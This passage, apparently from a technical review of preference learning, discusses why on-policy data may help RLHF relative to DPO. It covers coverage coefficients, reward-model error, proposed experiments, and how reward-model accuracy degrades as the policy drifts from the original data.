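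Neither account strictly requires fresh responses. Swamy and colleagues point out that one could in principle calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that a fixed source, designed before training, can provide nearly the best possible coverage for later rounds. A useful experiment would therefore use one reward model to relabel the old pairs and label an equal number of new ones. The benefit would come from the reward model if the relabelled old pairs worked equally well, and from the source of the responses if only the new pairs helped.

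Varying the number of comparisons would also help test whether coverage explains the advantage of on-policy data. If on-policy data only reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs, the gap should shrink as the dataset grows, but it should persist in much larger datasets if the off-policy source almost never produces the responses that matter.

### How both accounts can be true

The bounds of Song and colleagues have the form $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is the squared error. The argument for RLHF concerns $C$, while the argument that judging is simpler concerns $\varepsilon$, because a reward model may be more accurate than DPO after the same number of comparisons. The two advantages multiply, so a method with a fifth of the coverage coefficient and a quarter of the squared error would have a bound a tenth as large.

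The paraphrase experiment is also relevant to coverage. If a reward model can identify two responses as paraphrases, a label on one provides information about the other. The same comparisons therefore cover more responses for that model than for a policy that relies on exact wording.

Fresh responses can be useful without new labels partly because the reward model can rank some responses that nobody compared. Zhao and colleagues describe online preference training more as a way to expose ranking mistakes that don't show up in fixed comparisons than as a way to discover entirely new behaviour. Fresh responses help only while the reward model's rankings are right. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, and the policy's true win rate eventually fell too.
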